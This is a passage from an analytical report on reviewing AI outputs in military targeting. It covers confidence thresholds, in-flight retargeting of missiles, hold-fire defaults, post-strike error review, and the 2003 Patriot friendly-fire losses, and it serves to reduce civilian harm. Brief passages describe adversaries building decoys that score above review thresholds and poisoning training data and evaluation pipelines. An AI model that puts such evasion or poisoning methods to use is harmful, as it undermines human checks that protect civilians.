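The 75% comes from the Air Force test in which a targeting program was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, and then from one that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The confidence scores did not reveal this change. A rule that sent only outputs below 90% confidence to a reviewer would have missed most of the errors from a system like this.

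In war, conditions often change from those a model was trained on. ARI reports that Maven's image recognition was first trained on Middle Eastern data, mainly from Afghanistan, and was of little use in Ukraine until developers added satellite images of the country. A force that sorts outputs by confidence therefore has to remeasure how often high-scoring outputs are right whenever the region, season or sensor changes.

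Checking a random sample of the high-scoring outputs as well is a safeguard that takes little staff time. If a reviewer looks at 20 of the 700, fewer than one should be wrong while the scores are reliable. Under the conditions of the Air Force test, about 15 would be wrong and the reviewer would catch about 12, which would show that the threshold has failed. The check takes one person three hours and 20 minutes. It cannot bring back weapons already released, so the sample has to come from the first outputs in a new place, before the force acts on the rest.

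The main advantage of sorting by civilians nearby is that it does not depend on the confidence score. In the table, it removes only 60 more wrong outputs when the scores are unreliable, but those are the ones most likely to kill civilians. This method requires knowing where the civilians are. If an old map shows a school as part of a barracks, the building will end up on the target list and also be exempt from the check.

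Talbert would protect human judgement over irreversible decisions and let other steps run at machine speed. This works well for distinguishing between steps in targeting. A wrong order to point a camera at a farm wastes a minute of camera time, so it needs no second check. But nearly every strike is irreversible, so the criterion does little to reduce the number of strikes that need a second check.

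Talbert recommends hiding the confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, because people anchor on numbers. This would achieve little if only outputs scoring below 90% went to review, since the analyst would already know the score was below that level. Including the random sample and the outputs near civilians makes the score harder to guess. Talbert also wants questioning a target to take no more clicks than approving it.

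An enemy can also study any sorting rule and try to exploit it. In a training exercise that Talbert describes, an AI system monitored a hotel's surveillance cameras for a man who left by a side exit with his head lowered and a simple disguise. The system ranked that camera's footage low and ranked more confident matches elsewhere higher, so it missed him. An analyst found him later by rewinding the video and recognising his uneven walk. An enemy who wanted to cause a wrong engagement, rather than a missed target, would build decoys that score above the threshold so that no person checks them.

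### Checking while the weapon is in flight

A strike often leaves time for a check between launch and impact. If the weapon can change course, a reviewer can use that time without delaying the strike.

The Tomahawk cruise missile is the clearest case. The U.S. Navy's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile* (2021) lists a range of 1,600 kilometres for current versions and describes their speed only as "high subsonic". At an assumed 880 kilometres an hour, the missile takes about 109 minutes to fly its full range and 27 minutes to fly 400 kilometres. A ten-minute check that starts at launch ends when the missile has flown about 147 kilometres. If no reviewer is free for the first hour, the missile will have flown more than 1,000 kilometres before the check ends, and it will already have hit any closer target.

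According to the Navy's programme page, NAVAIR's *Tomahawk* (2025), operators can use a two-way satellite link to send a Block IV missile to any of 15 stored alternate targets or to any GPS coordinates. The missile can also circle over an area and photograph it. In a 2015 Navy test, one sent a picture to fleet headquarters and circled while awaiting instructions, according to Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting*. CSIS says the missile can loiter for hours, but circling uses fuel, so the published range implies much less time over a distant target.

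Lieutenant Byrnes, a strike officer on a destroyer that tested the system, described the messages in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (2005). A controller can ask the missile for its estimated time to target, which sets the deadline for the check. The controller can then switch it to an alternate mission stored before launch, plan a new route and target, or send new coordinates. Sending coordinates is quickest, but the missile flies straight to the new point on a route that doesn't account for terrain, enemy defences or airspace restrictions.

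NAVAIR and Byrnes both confirm that a controller can divert the missile, but neither mentions a simple order to abort. Sending the missile to coordinates in open sea or empty desert would presumably have much the same effect as cancelling the strike. Planners have to choose and check such a point before launch, because otherwise a controller with two minutes left may divert the missile from one unverified target to another.

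Other weapons allow much less, as the following table shows.

| Weapon | Can the force change the target after launch? |
|---|---|
| Tomahawk Block IV and Block V | Yes, by satellite message |
| Laser-guided and wire-guided munitions | Yes, while the operator is still guiding them |
| Earlier Tomahawks, now retired | No, although the missile could abort its own mission |
| Fire-and-forget homing missiles and torpedoes | No |
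| Unguided bombs, shells and rockets | No |

The directive gives laser-guided and wire-guided munitions as examples of weapons that an operator guides by hand. With a laser-guided bomb, the operator can move the laser spot to open ground while the bomb falls. The operator has little time to do this, since a bomb released from ten kilometres up reaches the ground in about 45 seconds if air resistance is ignored. The earlier Tomahawk aborted when its chance of destroying the target was too low, but this did not protect a school located at the target coordinates. A bomb that steers by satellite navigation but has no radio link belongs with the unguided weapons here, because nobody can send it a new order. For all of these, the parallel check has to happen while the aircraft is on its way and finish before the crew releases the weapon.

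In-flight checking also needs a working link, which an enemy may jam. If a check is forgotten before launch, usually no strike takes place, but after launch the missile will hit its target unless somebody intervenes, so a reviewer who is unsure or late has in effect approved the strike. Staff may also be reluctant to divert a missile that NAVAIR prices at about $3.64 million, although a useful alternate target would reduce the waste. The legal duty to cancel an attack on a target that turns out to be civilian continues during the flight, and meeting it depends on a reachable weapon and an attentive controller.

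### The claim that AI made civilian checks 97% faster

Software can also shorten the check itself. The 97% figure that Shoker and Dorsey questioned comes from the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The centre, which advises US forces on preventing harm to civilians, built a prototype AI assistant by loading its own reference material into AskSage, an AI platform the Army already used. It then worked with a company to connect the assistant to Maven. The centre says that during the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercise, civil affairs staff shortened their timeline for "validating civilian environment information" by 97%.

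The centre that made this claim also made the tool, and it gives no baseline time, number of cases or error rate. Press accounts have changed the claim slightly. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) refers to the time to "produce civilian assessments", which is a different task from validating existing information. A tool might write an assessment in seconds without confirming anything in it.

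A 97% cut would shorten a ten-hour job to 18 minutes, or a ten-minute check to 18 seconds. If the shorter check still stopped 80% of wrong outputs, the force could check 1,000 targets in five person-hours instead of 167 without letting more errors through. If it stopped only 50%, then 50 of 100 wrong outputs would get through instead of 20. The published figure is compatible with both results. Eighteen seconds is also close to the time that Lavender's reviewers reportedly spent on each name, so it matters a lot whether the software or the person looks at the underlying sources.

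The exercise may have been an easy test. In the same report, the centre describes a "ubiquitous gap" in how realistically military exercises represent civilians. If the simulated towns contained few schools with outdated records, the assistant had few chances to miss one. St Clair (2025), in *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*, calls Scarlet Dragon the corps' premier innovation exercise, and such an event is good for finding out whether a new tool is useful. Three other Army corps asked for enhanced versions of the assistant, which suggests that staff found it useful. The Army could test its accuracy by running a reliance drill with and without the assistant.

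Prototypes can also be fast because they lack safeguards. Major General Claude told Breaking Defense that the two-week sprints in the Air Force's planning experiments left no time to build in "all the checks and balances", and that a system for real use would take longer to develop. Adding those checks may make the system slower.

The centre best placed to test the assistant shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. With fewer staff, a faster tool is more attractive, but its errors are harder to find. An unnamed defence official told The Intercept that the centre's map layer of civilian sites in Maven gave civilians a "better layer of protection", but this is an opinion about a related tool and can't replace an error rate.

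### When time runs out before the check is finished

Whichever method a force uses, some checks will not finish before it is too late to fire. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether the weapon should fire or hold fire in those cases.

The choice depends on the same quantities as the decision to run a check at all: the chance of a wrong output (p), the harm of a wrong engagement (H) and the cost of a lost target (V). Holding fire is the better default if

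p × H > (1 − p) × V.

When one output in ten is wrong, this holds only if a wrong engagement is more than nine times as bad as losing a correct one.

For a planned strike the threshold is far lower, because holding fire usually postpones the strike without losing the target. If the delay loses one target in 20, the expected loss from holding is V/20, and holding is better whenever H is more than 0.45 times V. Almost anyone would agree that a building that may contain civilians meets that threshold. The default should be to hold fire, and a commander who wants to strike anyway should have to say so. Talbert proposes a simple version: the person authorising a strike states in one sentence why this target meets the criteria at this moment, and authorisation pauses if they can't.

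A battery that holds fire on an incoming missile will not get another chance to stop it. If the missile is heading for a crowded base, holding fire may lose dozens of lives, while a wrong shot at an empty patch of sky wastes one interceptor. Proceeding is then the better default, provided most alarms are real. But if 95% of the objects that a battery classifies as missiles are friendly aircraft, holding fire is better even if a missile would kill ten times as many people as a wrong shot. The default for air defence should therefore be to proceed during a missile attack and to hold when the sky is full of returning jets.

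Checks on easy cases finish early, so the outputs still under review at the deadline are likely to include more errors than average. Whoever sets the default should use the error rate for those outputs, which may be well above the 10% rate for all outputs.

Changing a default can itself cause errors. After the Tornado shootdown in 2003, the US Army ordered Patriot launchers to stay on standby, so that firing required a deliberate human step. Later in the war, a tactical director ordered launchers to "ready" to prepare them. ARI recounts that the system then engaged automatically and shot down a second friendly aircraft. The director either did not know that "ready" allowed automatic firing or had forgotten it under pressure. A force that changes its default during operations has to make the current setting obvious and keep the command to prepare separate from the command to fire.

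US policy already has one hold-fire default, the directive's rule for a weapon that cannot stay within its intended limits. The rule does not cover cases where a person's review of the target is incomplete. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, in a letter to Hegseth, listed the ability to terminate among the directive's protections and warned that reducing safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm. Gallego (2026) also asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

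If a weapon can loiter, planners could launch it before the check is finished, send it to a holding point, and direct it to the target only after the check has passed. If jamming cut the link before then, the force would lose a missile instead of hitting an unverified building.

### Whether fixed rules do better than a hurried override

Choosing a default in advance takes a decision away from the person on duty. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that militaries should set such defaults much more widely. He says a last-minute human override is least reliable when the stakes are highest, because the operator is short of time, under stress and no better informed than the system.

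Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to such a vehicle. They have to judge from its movements, its timing and what is normal in the area. Defenders of the override say that no one can write such judgement down. Santoro replies that cues regular enough to guide a person could in principle go into a model. If the cues are not regular, he argues, the person is relying on intuition shaped by fatigue and stress, which is a poor basis for killing someone.

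He also argues that the balance between missed threats and civilian deaths is a matter of policy. In the earlier example with ten-minute windows, the check was worthwhile if a wrong engagement was at least 2.2 times as bad as missing a correct one. An operator who put the ratio at two would skip the check, while a colleague who put it at five would run it, so civilians' safety would depend on who was on shift. A government that sets the ratio once can defend it in public and apply it everywhere.

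The Kabul strike gives his argument some support. If a rule had required someone to search the compound for civilians immediately before launch, they might have seen the child on the video.

The usual objection is that combat is too varied for rules written beforehand. Santoro answers that a situation too strange for a model trained on extensive data will probably also be too strange for one hurried operator. This is persuasive when both have the same data, but a person can sometimes get information the system lacks, for instance by calling a unit on the ground. A person may also notice that a situation is strange and hold back. A fixed rule can require the system to hold fire in unfamiliar cases, but the system may fail to recognize them, as when the Air Force's missile detector reported 90% confidence in an unfamiliar case.

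His claim about cues also depends on data that may not exist. Defense One reports that militaries have plenty of overhead images but few of any other kind, and that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians. A pattern that an experienced soldier has learned from a few dozen vans may be real but too rare to train a model on. Fixed rules are also easier for an enemy to learn and exploit than the varied judgements of many operators.

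Santoro offers no experiment comparing fixed rules with human overrides, so his argument rests on reasoning alone. That reasoning is strong for missile defence and for overrides made within a few seconds. It does not apply to planned strikes, where a reviewer has hours and can check separate sources, and Santoro criticises only operators who have neither that time nor those sources.

He would still have people set the rules before deployment and then watch the system's overall behaviour for signs of failure, such as a shift in the kinds of targets it engages. Some shifts are obvious at once, but a rising error rate is harder to detect. If the share of wrong engagements doubled from 10% to 20%, a monitor would need to know the outcome of roughly 100 engagements to be reasonably sure of the change, and about 20 of those would already have been wrong. In combat, those outcomes are often unknown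 until someone investigates what the weapon hit.

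## How delayed error review works and what it can prevent

Delayed error review includes finding out what a weapon hit, but it cannot undo the strike. If a strike kills a farmer because a model misidentified his truck as a rocket launcher, the review can protect only other people, and only if correcting the cause of the error prevents later wrong strikes.

### From a wrong strike to a corrected system

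Suppose a drone films a farm truck carrying pipes, a model labels it a launcher, an officer approves a strike and a missile destroys the truck. Reviewers first need the images the model received, its label and confidence score, the software version, and a log of what the officer opened before approving the strike. The software has to save all of this at the time, because engineers may have replaced the model by the time of the review, and a language model can give different answers to the same request. Without a log, reviewers may not know whether an AI output played a part. Oliverio reports that this problem and the difficulty of reconstructing an AI recommendation both came up at the September 2026 hearing in Washington.

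Reviewers then have to establish what the missile hit. Battle damage assessment usually begins with aerial images, which can miss people inside or under a building. The Intercept (2020) describes an unpublished Defense Department study of strikes in Afghanistan. In 90% of the cases in the study, the first aerial assessment missed civilian casualties that ground forces later found. Ground forces probably investigated these strikes because someone already suspected casualties, so the share for all strikes may be lower. Even so, an aerial assessment that reports no civilian deaths is weak evidence that there were none.

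*In Search of Answers*, a study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and a Columbia University institute, examined 228 US investigations of possible civilian harm between 2002 and 2015. Investigators had visited the site of the incident in only 16% of them, according to The Intercept. The study recommended more site visits and more interviews with civilian witnesses. Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm* notes that the military itself calls careful investigations necessary for learning from mistakes.

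Reviewers may be unable to visit the site of a strike because the enemy holds it, or because a force that fights only from the air has nobody nearby. They can still telephone witnesses, study residents' videos and compare satellite pictures, but this takes staff. The DoW Inspector General (2026), the Department of War's internal watchdog, reported that the department had lost or reassigned many of the people working on civilian harm.

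If reviewers have only the original sensors, they may repeat the original error. A camera that made the truck look like a launcher may make the wreck look like a destroyed launcher. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop* of a feedback loop in which a force learns the effects of its actions through the same data systems that informed the decision, and so infers outcomes instead of observing them. Such a review is open to the same common-cause error as a second check that relies on the same data as the first.

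Suppose 100 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong object, and an assessment using the same imagery detects ten of these errors. The force will believe its error rate is 1% when it is 10%. If engineers then use the results as training data, they will add 90 wrong objects labelled as confirmed targets, and the next version of the model may make the same mistake with more confidence.

Once reviewers know that the missile hit a farm truck, they have to find out why. The training images may have contained no trucks carrying pipes, an old intelligence report may have placed a launcher on that road, or the officer may have had only 20 seconds to decide. Engineers can test these explanations separately. They can edit the pipes out of the image or remove the old report, then see whether the model's label changes. They can also give the same file to other officers with more time. If several causes contributed,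 correcting one may prevent only some of the later errors.

Attribution is harder for plans and rankings. *From Reliability to Fit* points out that a failed plan may have been the best one available, while a successful plan may have rested on spurious correlations. Reviewers who judge these outputs only by their results may therefore correct good advice and miss bad advice.

How long a correction takes depends on what caused the error. Staff can delete an outdated database entry in minutes, and a commander can order a change in procedure the same day. Retraining a detector takes longer because engineers need many pictures of trucks carrying pipes, and one wreck provides very few.

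Engineers then have to test the new version on the failed case and on a large set of older ones. Suppose the old model classified 900 of 1,000 objects correctly and the new one classifies 930 correctly. The new model may have corrected 50 of the old errors and made 20 new ones. If all 20 are misclassified school buses, the new model is more dangerous despite its higher score.

Finally, the correction has to reach every unit whose system has the fault. A unit with no network connection may keep the old version for weeks, and another office may buy the same model without learning of the problem. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found a civilian example at FEMA, the US disaster agency. Officials there told a vendor that its model had trouble telling types of dwellings apart but did not document this feedback, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating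 the same mistakes*. The GAO recommended that four agencies, including the Defense Department, systematically collect such lessons. The Pentagon has few people to spread them. The GAO found that the division that helps teach staff the responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to the public broadcaster WSKG.

### Audits, incident reports and records

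Most wrong engagements are never reviewed. In *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making*, Waldman and Paradis (2022) propose an automatic review of any US strike that bypasses the normal targeting process. They are mainly concerned with strikes that forces justify as self-defence, which can skip the usual legal and technical steps. One Air Force officer told The New York Times that such strikes made up about 80% of US sorties against the Islamic State group by late 2018.

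Under the proposal, an independent team would audit each of these strikes, and the audit would be lighter if the unit had followed more of the normal steps beforehand. Waldman and Paradis expect people to take more care when they know that someone will check their work. The audit could prevent harm before it produced any findings, since a unit that wanted to avoid a full audit would have a reason to verify its target. They cite as precedent an Israeli Supreme Court ruling that made an independent investigation after the attack a condition of targeted killings. They present no evidence that the ruling made such attacks more accurate.

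The strikes Waldman and Paradis most want to audit also leave the least evidence. They cite a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that the team tracking civilian harm in the campaign against the Islamic State received much less video of self-defence strikes than of planned ones. The team also had to rely on the Iraqi military's unreliable assessments for strikes requested by partner forces. A rule requiring audits of such strikes would therefore also have to require forces to record them.

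Their trigger would also miss some AI errors. If an outdated database entry passed through every step of a planned strike, a unit that had followed the process would face no automatic audit. A force could cover such cases by also auditing a random sample of all its strikes. If one cause of error affects 2% of strikes, a random sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one case, and a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance. The sample also gives an estimate of the overall error rate. Complaints and press reports cannot provide one because they come mostly from places where someone survived to complain or a reporter could go.

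A force can learn of other errors through its own people's incident reports. Reports of near misses are especially useful because reviewers can learn from them before anyone dies. In October 2026, two Democratic members of Congress cited a case in which the US military prepared to intercept a misidentified ship, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Their letter described this as a misuse of AI that could easily have led to war with China. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would record such near misses and system failures in a single repository. But people can report only the errors they notice, and they may keep quiet if a report could end their career. A rise in reports may therefore mean that a system has got worse or that its users are more willing to report errors.

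Audits and reports both depend on records. The US National Archives advises agencies to keep records of their AI use and its results when they rely on them to make decisions, according to FedScoop. This would preserve the label "launcher", but reviewers also need the image and the software version to find out why the model produced it. For language models, they need the request, the documents the model retrieved and the full answer. Storing all this for thousands of outputs a day costs money, and the archive would be valuable to an enemy who stole it. A force can reduce the cost by keeping complete records only for all strikes, all outputs that a person rejected and a random sample of the rest.

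In September 2026 Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials, concerned that the department had put AI adoption ahead of governance and that this may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations. They wanted an investigation, according to *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026). A special inquiry can examine a few serious cases, but it would have trouble finding a pattern if nobody kept records of ordinary cases.

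### What Ukraine's strike videos record

Ukraine shows that a military can collect and check outcome data during a large war. Its drone units earn points for hits on Russian soldiers and equipment, which they exchange for new drones and other supplies. To claim points, a unit uploads a video, and analysts in Kyiv verify the strike and classify the target as hit or destroyed, according to BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. Some claims include a second video of the result from a surveillance drone, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes. This gives the analysts a view from a camera that did not guide the attack.

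In *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports 200,218 confirmed hits in June 2026, almost double the January total. The count includes drones shot down in flight. If analysts spent one minute on the video of each hit, reviewing a day's videos would take about 111 person-hours, or 14 people working eight hours each, which a large army could staff. Nearly 95% of drone units have joined the programme, according to the ministry's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment were supplied* (2026).

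People outside a unit confirm the hits it claims. The ministry's *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* names a government innovation fund as the verifier and reports 30,246 Russian soldiers killed or wounded in August. UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the Defense Forces have struck 302,000* (2026) gives the ministry's figure for the same month as 29,554, about 2% lower. The ministry's March figure also fell by about 4%, from more than 35,300 to 33,989. Analysts may have later rejected some claims, or the ministry may have changed what it counted.

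For error review, the main gap in the uploaded videos is attacks on the wrong target. A crew that mistakes a civilian car for a military one has no reason to upload the video, since the strike earns no points. The analysts check whether a drone hit something on the points list. Nobody has to record what an AI system first labelled the object, although DELTA includes software that automatically detects objects in drone video. The videos also leave out real targets that the software failed to flag.

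Another part of DELTA records more than hits. Ukrainian forces logged 1.8 million mission results there in September, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have shot down* (2026). That is about nine times the number of hits in June, so it probably includes many missions that hit nothing. If crews also recorded the software's label and a verified identity for each target, Ukraine could measure how often the software was wrong and under what conditions.

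Rewards can distort the data. One soldier complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points. A model trained on those videos could learn to treat wrecks as good targets. The points also influence which targets crews choose. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, told the BBC that he could see motivation change when the point values changed. A force that wanted crews to report errors honestly could give points for reporting a misidentification, or at least avoid penalizing crews that report one.

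Ukraine's method would be harder to use elsewhere because it relies on drones that film their own attacks, along a front line that other drones watch all day. When a cruise missile hits a building far inside enemy territory, the only evidence may be a satellite picture of a damaged roof.

### How many wrong engagements a review can prevent

A simple formula gives the benefit within one campaign. Let w be the number of wrong engagements a day, s the share that come from recurring causes, and e the share of those that a correction removes. If the campaign lasts D days and the corrected system reaches units after L days, the number of wrong engagements avoided is

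w × s × e × (D − L),

or zero if L is longer than D.

Suppose there are five wrong engagements a day for 30 days, or 150 in total without a review. If 60% of them come from recurring causes and the correction removes 80% of those, it prevents 2.4 wrong engagements a day once it arrives. The table also shows a campaign with the same total in which 90 wrong engagements happen on the first day, because the force strikes most of its targets then, and the other 60 are spread evenly over the remaining 29 days.

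| Review lag | Avoided at a steady pace | Avoided when 60% happen on day one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 65 | 27 |
| 10 days | 48 | 20 |
| 25 days | 12 | 5 |
| 40 days | 0 | 0 |

In the second campaign, even a correction ready at the start of day two would avoid only 29 of the 150. The other remedies for a heavy first day are checks on the target list before the war and second checks during that day.

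The US campaign against Iran was less concentrated than this, since the opening day accounted for only about 8% of the targets struck by 9 April. A week-long review could have improved most of the later strikes if it had found causes that were still producing errors.

The value of s is the least certain part of the calculation. The New York Times found in US military records of air strikes that the same intelligence and surveillance breakdowns occurred repeatedly, and that confirmation bias was a frequent cause. This suggests that s is substantial, but it doesn't justify choosing 60% over 40% or 80%. The formula also holds the correction's effectiveness constant from the day it arrives until the end, although the enemy and the season may change.

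L includes the time before reviewers can recognise a cause. In the example, recurring causes produce three wrong engagements a day. If there are six equally common causes, each produces one about every two days, so reviewers who want three examples before they act will wait about six days. If aerial assessments miss nine wrong engagements in ten, the average wait for even one recognised example of a given cause grows to 20 days. Better information about what the weapon hit may therefore shorten the review more than faster engineering would.

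A correction that arrives after 40 days is too late to protect civilians in this campaign, but it may help in the next one. If the force keeps the correction and uses the system in similar conditions, the benefit could be larger than any in the table, which is a good reason to finish a slow investigation.

### Where no second check fits

Review is most valuable for engagements too fast for a second check, where even a five-second delay can prevent far more correct engagements than wrong ones. Reviewers can study the recordings that evening without delaying any interceptions. If they find that the radar software misclassifies a certain type of friendly jet as a missile, engineers can correct the error in every battery that uses the software.

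Delayed review may reveal a fault only after a wrong engagement, and in missile defence a single one can kill an aircrew. Reviewers can reduce this problem by studying outputs that did not lead to a launch. A battery may track hundreds of friendly flights a week, and the airspace records show what each one was. If the software labels three of them as missiles while the launchers are on standby, reviewers have three examples of the fault without a death. They can look for the cause before the battery next has permission to fire automatically.

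Vehicle protection systems offer fewer of these examples because rockets are rare, but soldiers can report whenever the system fires at nothing or fails to fire. Engineers can then replay the radar signal, and they can test a changed version of the software on recorded signals many thousands of times before a crew depends on it.

Review can also improve the second checks that do fit in the time available. Reviewers can estimate a check's false rejections by counting how many of a sample of the outputs it stopped were correct. They can also examine the errors that got past the check to learn how many it shares with the first system. Most of the earlier calculations assumed values for these quantities, and a force needs records to replace those assumptions.

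None of this justifies skipping a second check when there is time for one. Because a review happens after the first building is hit by mistake, only a second check can protect the people inside it, though a review can still protect people in buildings that might be hit later.

### When people correct the wrong thing

A review can make a system worse if the reviewers blame the wrong cause. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied how people adjust after a bad result when several decisions contributed to it. They recruited 30 people and analysed data from 26, all video game players aged 18 to 39.

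Each participant commanded a naval force with five aircraft and played six test games of up to seven minutes. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and another how many should attack the enemy's. The player had 30 seconds to decide. A message at the end gave the score, which depended on the damage to the two carriers, and showed any negative score as zero.

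Neither adviser was always right. The defensive adviser tended to send aircraft immediately and in a group, but players scored better when they sent defenders later and a few at a time. Attack timing mattered less. Yet after a bad game, many players kept the same overall defence and delayed their attack. They did this much less often after a good game, and the previous result had a statistically significant effect on changes in attack timing (p = 0.002). Parakh and Feigh suggest that players attributed the loss to too little defence and held aircraft back, without correcting how they used their defenders.

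Large losses also made players more cautious. After scores of −4 or worse, they moved towards defensive strategies significantly more than after scores of +4 or better (p = 0.043). With thresholds of −1 and +1, the difference was not significant (p = 0.135). A military could react similarly to a widely reported wrong strike, by tightening whatever rule seems most protective, whether or not that rule had failed.

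The experiment does not show that delay caused the mistakes, because no group received immediate feedback on each decision and players could see running scores during the game. Parakh and Feigh identified the best strategy from results in the game and did not analyse the players' explanations, so the claim that players blamed the wrong adviser is an inference from what the players did next. The players had no logs or investigators, so the result is most relevant to a commander who changes a procedure after seeing only a bad outcome. It supports taking time to work out what caused the outcome before making a change.

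The formula can show when a longer review is worthwhile. Suppose a quick review takes three days and finds the right cause half the time, while a fuller one takes ten days and finds it 90% of the time. In the steady campaign, the quick review prevents about 32 wrong engagements on average and the fuller one about 43. If a correction aimed at the wrong cause also adds one wrong engagement a day, those averages fall to about 19 and 41. The quick review could do better in a shorter campaign, since a ten-day review can't prevent any wrong engagements in a campaign that lasts nine days.

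After the strike on the farm truck, the commander could require a person to check every "launcher" label on that road until reviewers know more. This would take time and might mean missing some real targets, but it works whether the fault lies in the training images or the old report. The reviewers can then take ten days instead of rushing a correction, and the system does not run unchanged in the meantime.

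Fabricated evidence can also lead careful reviewers to the wrong conclusion. In June 2026 the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, reported that Russia appeared to be using footage of flag raisings, possibly AI-generated, as proof of gains it had not made. ComplexDiscovery's *When the flag may be fake* describes the clips. An enemy could similarly release a fake video of dead civilians at a real military site to make the force stop trusting a detector that works. It could also burn a decoy convincingly enough that reviewers record a destroyed launcher, and engineers might then train the next model to identify that decoy's shape as a launcher.

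An enemy with access to the military's networks could alter the records directly. The definitions in S.4656, a defence AI bill before the U.S. Congress, cover the poisoning or unauthorised alteration of training data, monitoring systems and evaluation pipelines (the software and data engineers use to test a model). If an attacker changes both the training data and the test, the new version of the model can learn the planted error and still pass.

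Reviewers can protect themselves by keeping the original file for each piece of feedback, recording who supplied it, and looking for a second source before using the feedback for training. Engineers should keep some verified cases on a separate system and test every new version against them. They should also keep the previous version ready to reinstall, but reinstalling it is safe only if they know which version first contained the bad data.

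## What past reviews changed

Past reviews rarely led to corrections before the fighting ended. Most of them dealt with human mistakes or older automation, and the forces involved seldom measured whether mistaken engagements became less common afterwards.

### Three friendly aircraft in 2003

US Patriot batteries misidentified three friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The first was the British Tornado, shot down on 22 March 2003 (23 March local time). On 24 March a Patriot targeted a US F-16. The Patriot's crew had left it in automatic mode while they took cover, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The F-16 pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at its radar, but nobody died. On 2 April two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant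 Nathan White, according to The Register (2004).

Patriot is rule-based automation, not machine learning. ARI describes its software as IF-THEN code, which always gives the same output for the same input and lets engineers trace why. This made its errors easier to explain than a trained model's, and British investigators could name the rule that the Tornado had matched. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer identifies hostile missiles partly by their flight profile and their failure to reply to its electronic query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

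The board listed eight contributory factors, several of which were failures of second checks. Coalition aircraft could answer an encrypted query (Mode 4) and an unencrypted one (Mode 1). The Tornado did not answer on Mode 4, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could not try Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. If the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, both queries would have failed from a common cause.

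The board concluded that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting for part of the minute they had would also have been risky, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been flying at their radar.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, examined all three incidents and pointed to the number of friendly aircraft flying. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. Three known misidentifications in 41,000 sorties is about one in 14,000. But with so few enemy missiles, two of the 11 Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, the 18% rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

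The panel thought Patriot's largely automatic operation would be needed in a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to these conditions. Automatic operation had also protected people. The panel counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the targeted missiles caused damage or deaths.

### Whether a faster review would have saved the last pilot

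Formal findings came long after the campaign had ended.

| Review or order | Date | Time after the Tornado shooting | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army order to Patriot units | Before 2 April 2003 | Days | Keep launchers on standby |
| Army lessons-learned briefing | By July 2003 | About 4 months | Operate manually; set safe areas for friendly aircraft |
| British board of inquiry | May 2004 | Nearly 14 months | Test each transponder after take-off; warn aircrew of every failure |
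| Defense Science Board summary | January 2005 | About 22 months | Fix Mode 4; create safe return corridors; give operators more control |

The published US finding on the Tornado was narrower than the British one. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the jet's transponder and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules. A force acting only on that finding would have repaired transponders and left the Patriot's criteria and training unchanged.

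The F/A-18 was lost eleven days after the Tornado. A review completed in that time could have prevented the second loss only by correcting something that contributed to both. The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so narrowing the rule it applied to the Tornado would not have protected the F/A-18.

Automatic firing was a more general problem. The Army's standby order addressed it within days but did not prevent White's death, because it relied on people knowing, under pressure, that the "ready" command allowed automatic firing.

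Other measures would have needed no new software. Headquarters could have sent every battery the Mode 1 codes, routed returning aircraft away from Patriot sites, and told batteries with poor links to call before firing whenever they had time. These steps might have saved the pilot, but the Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exactly why such incidents happened.

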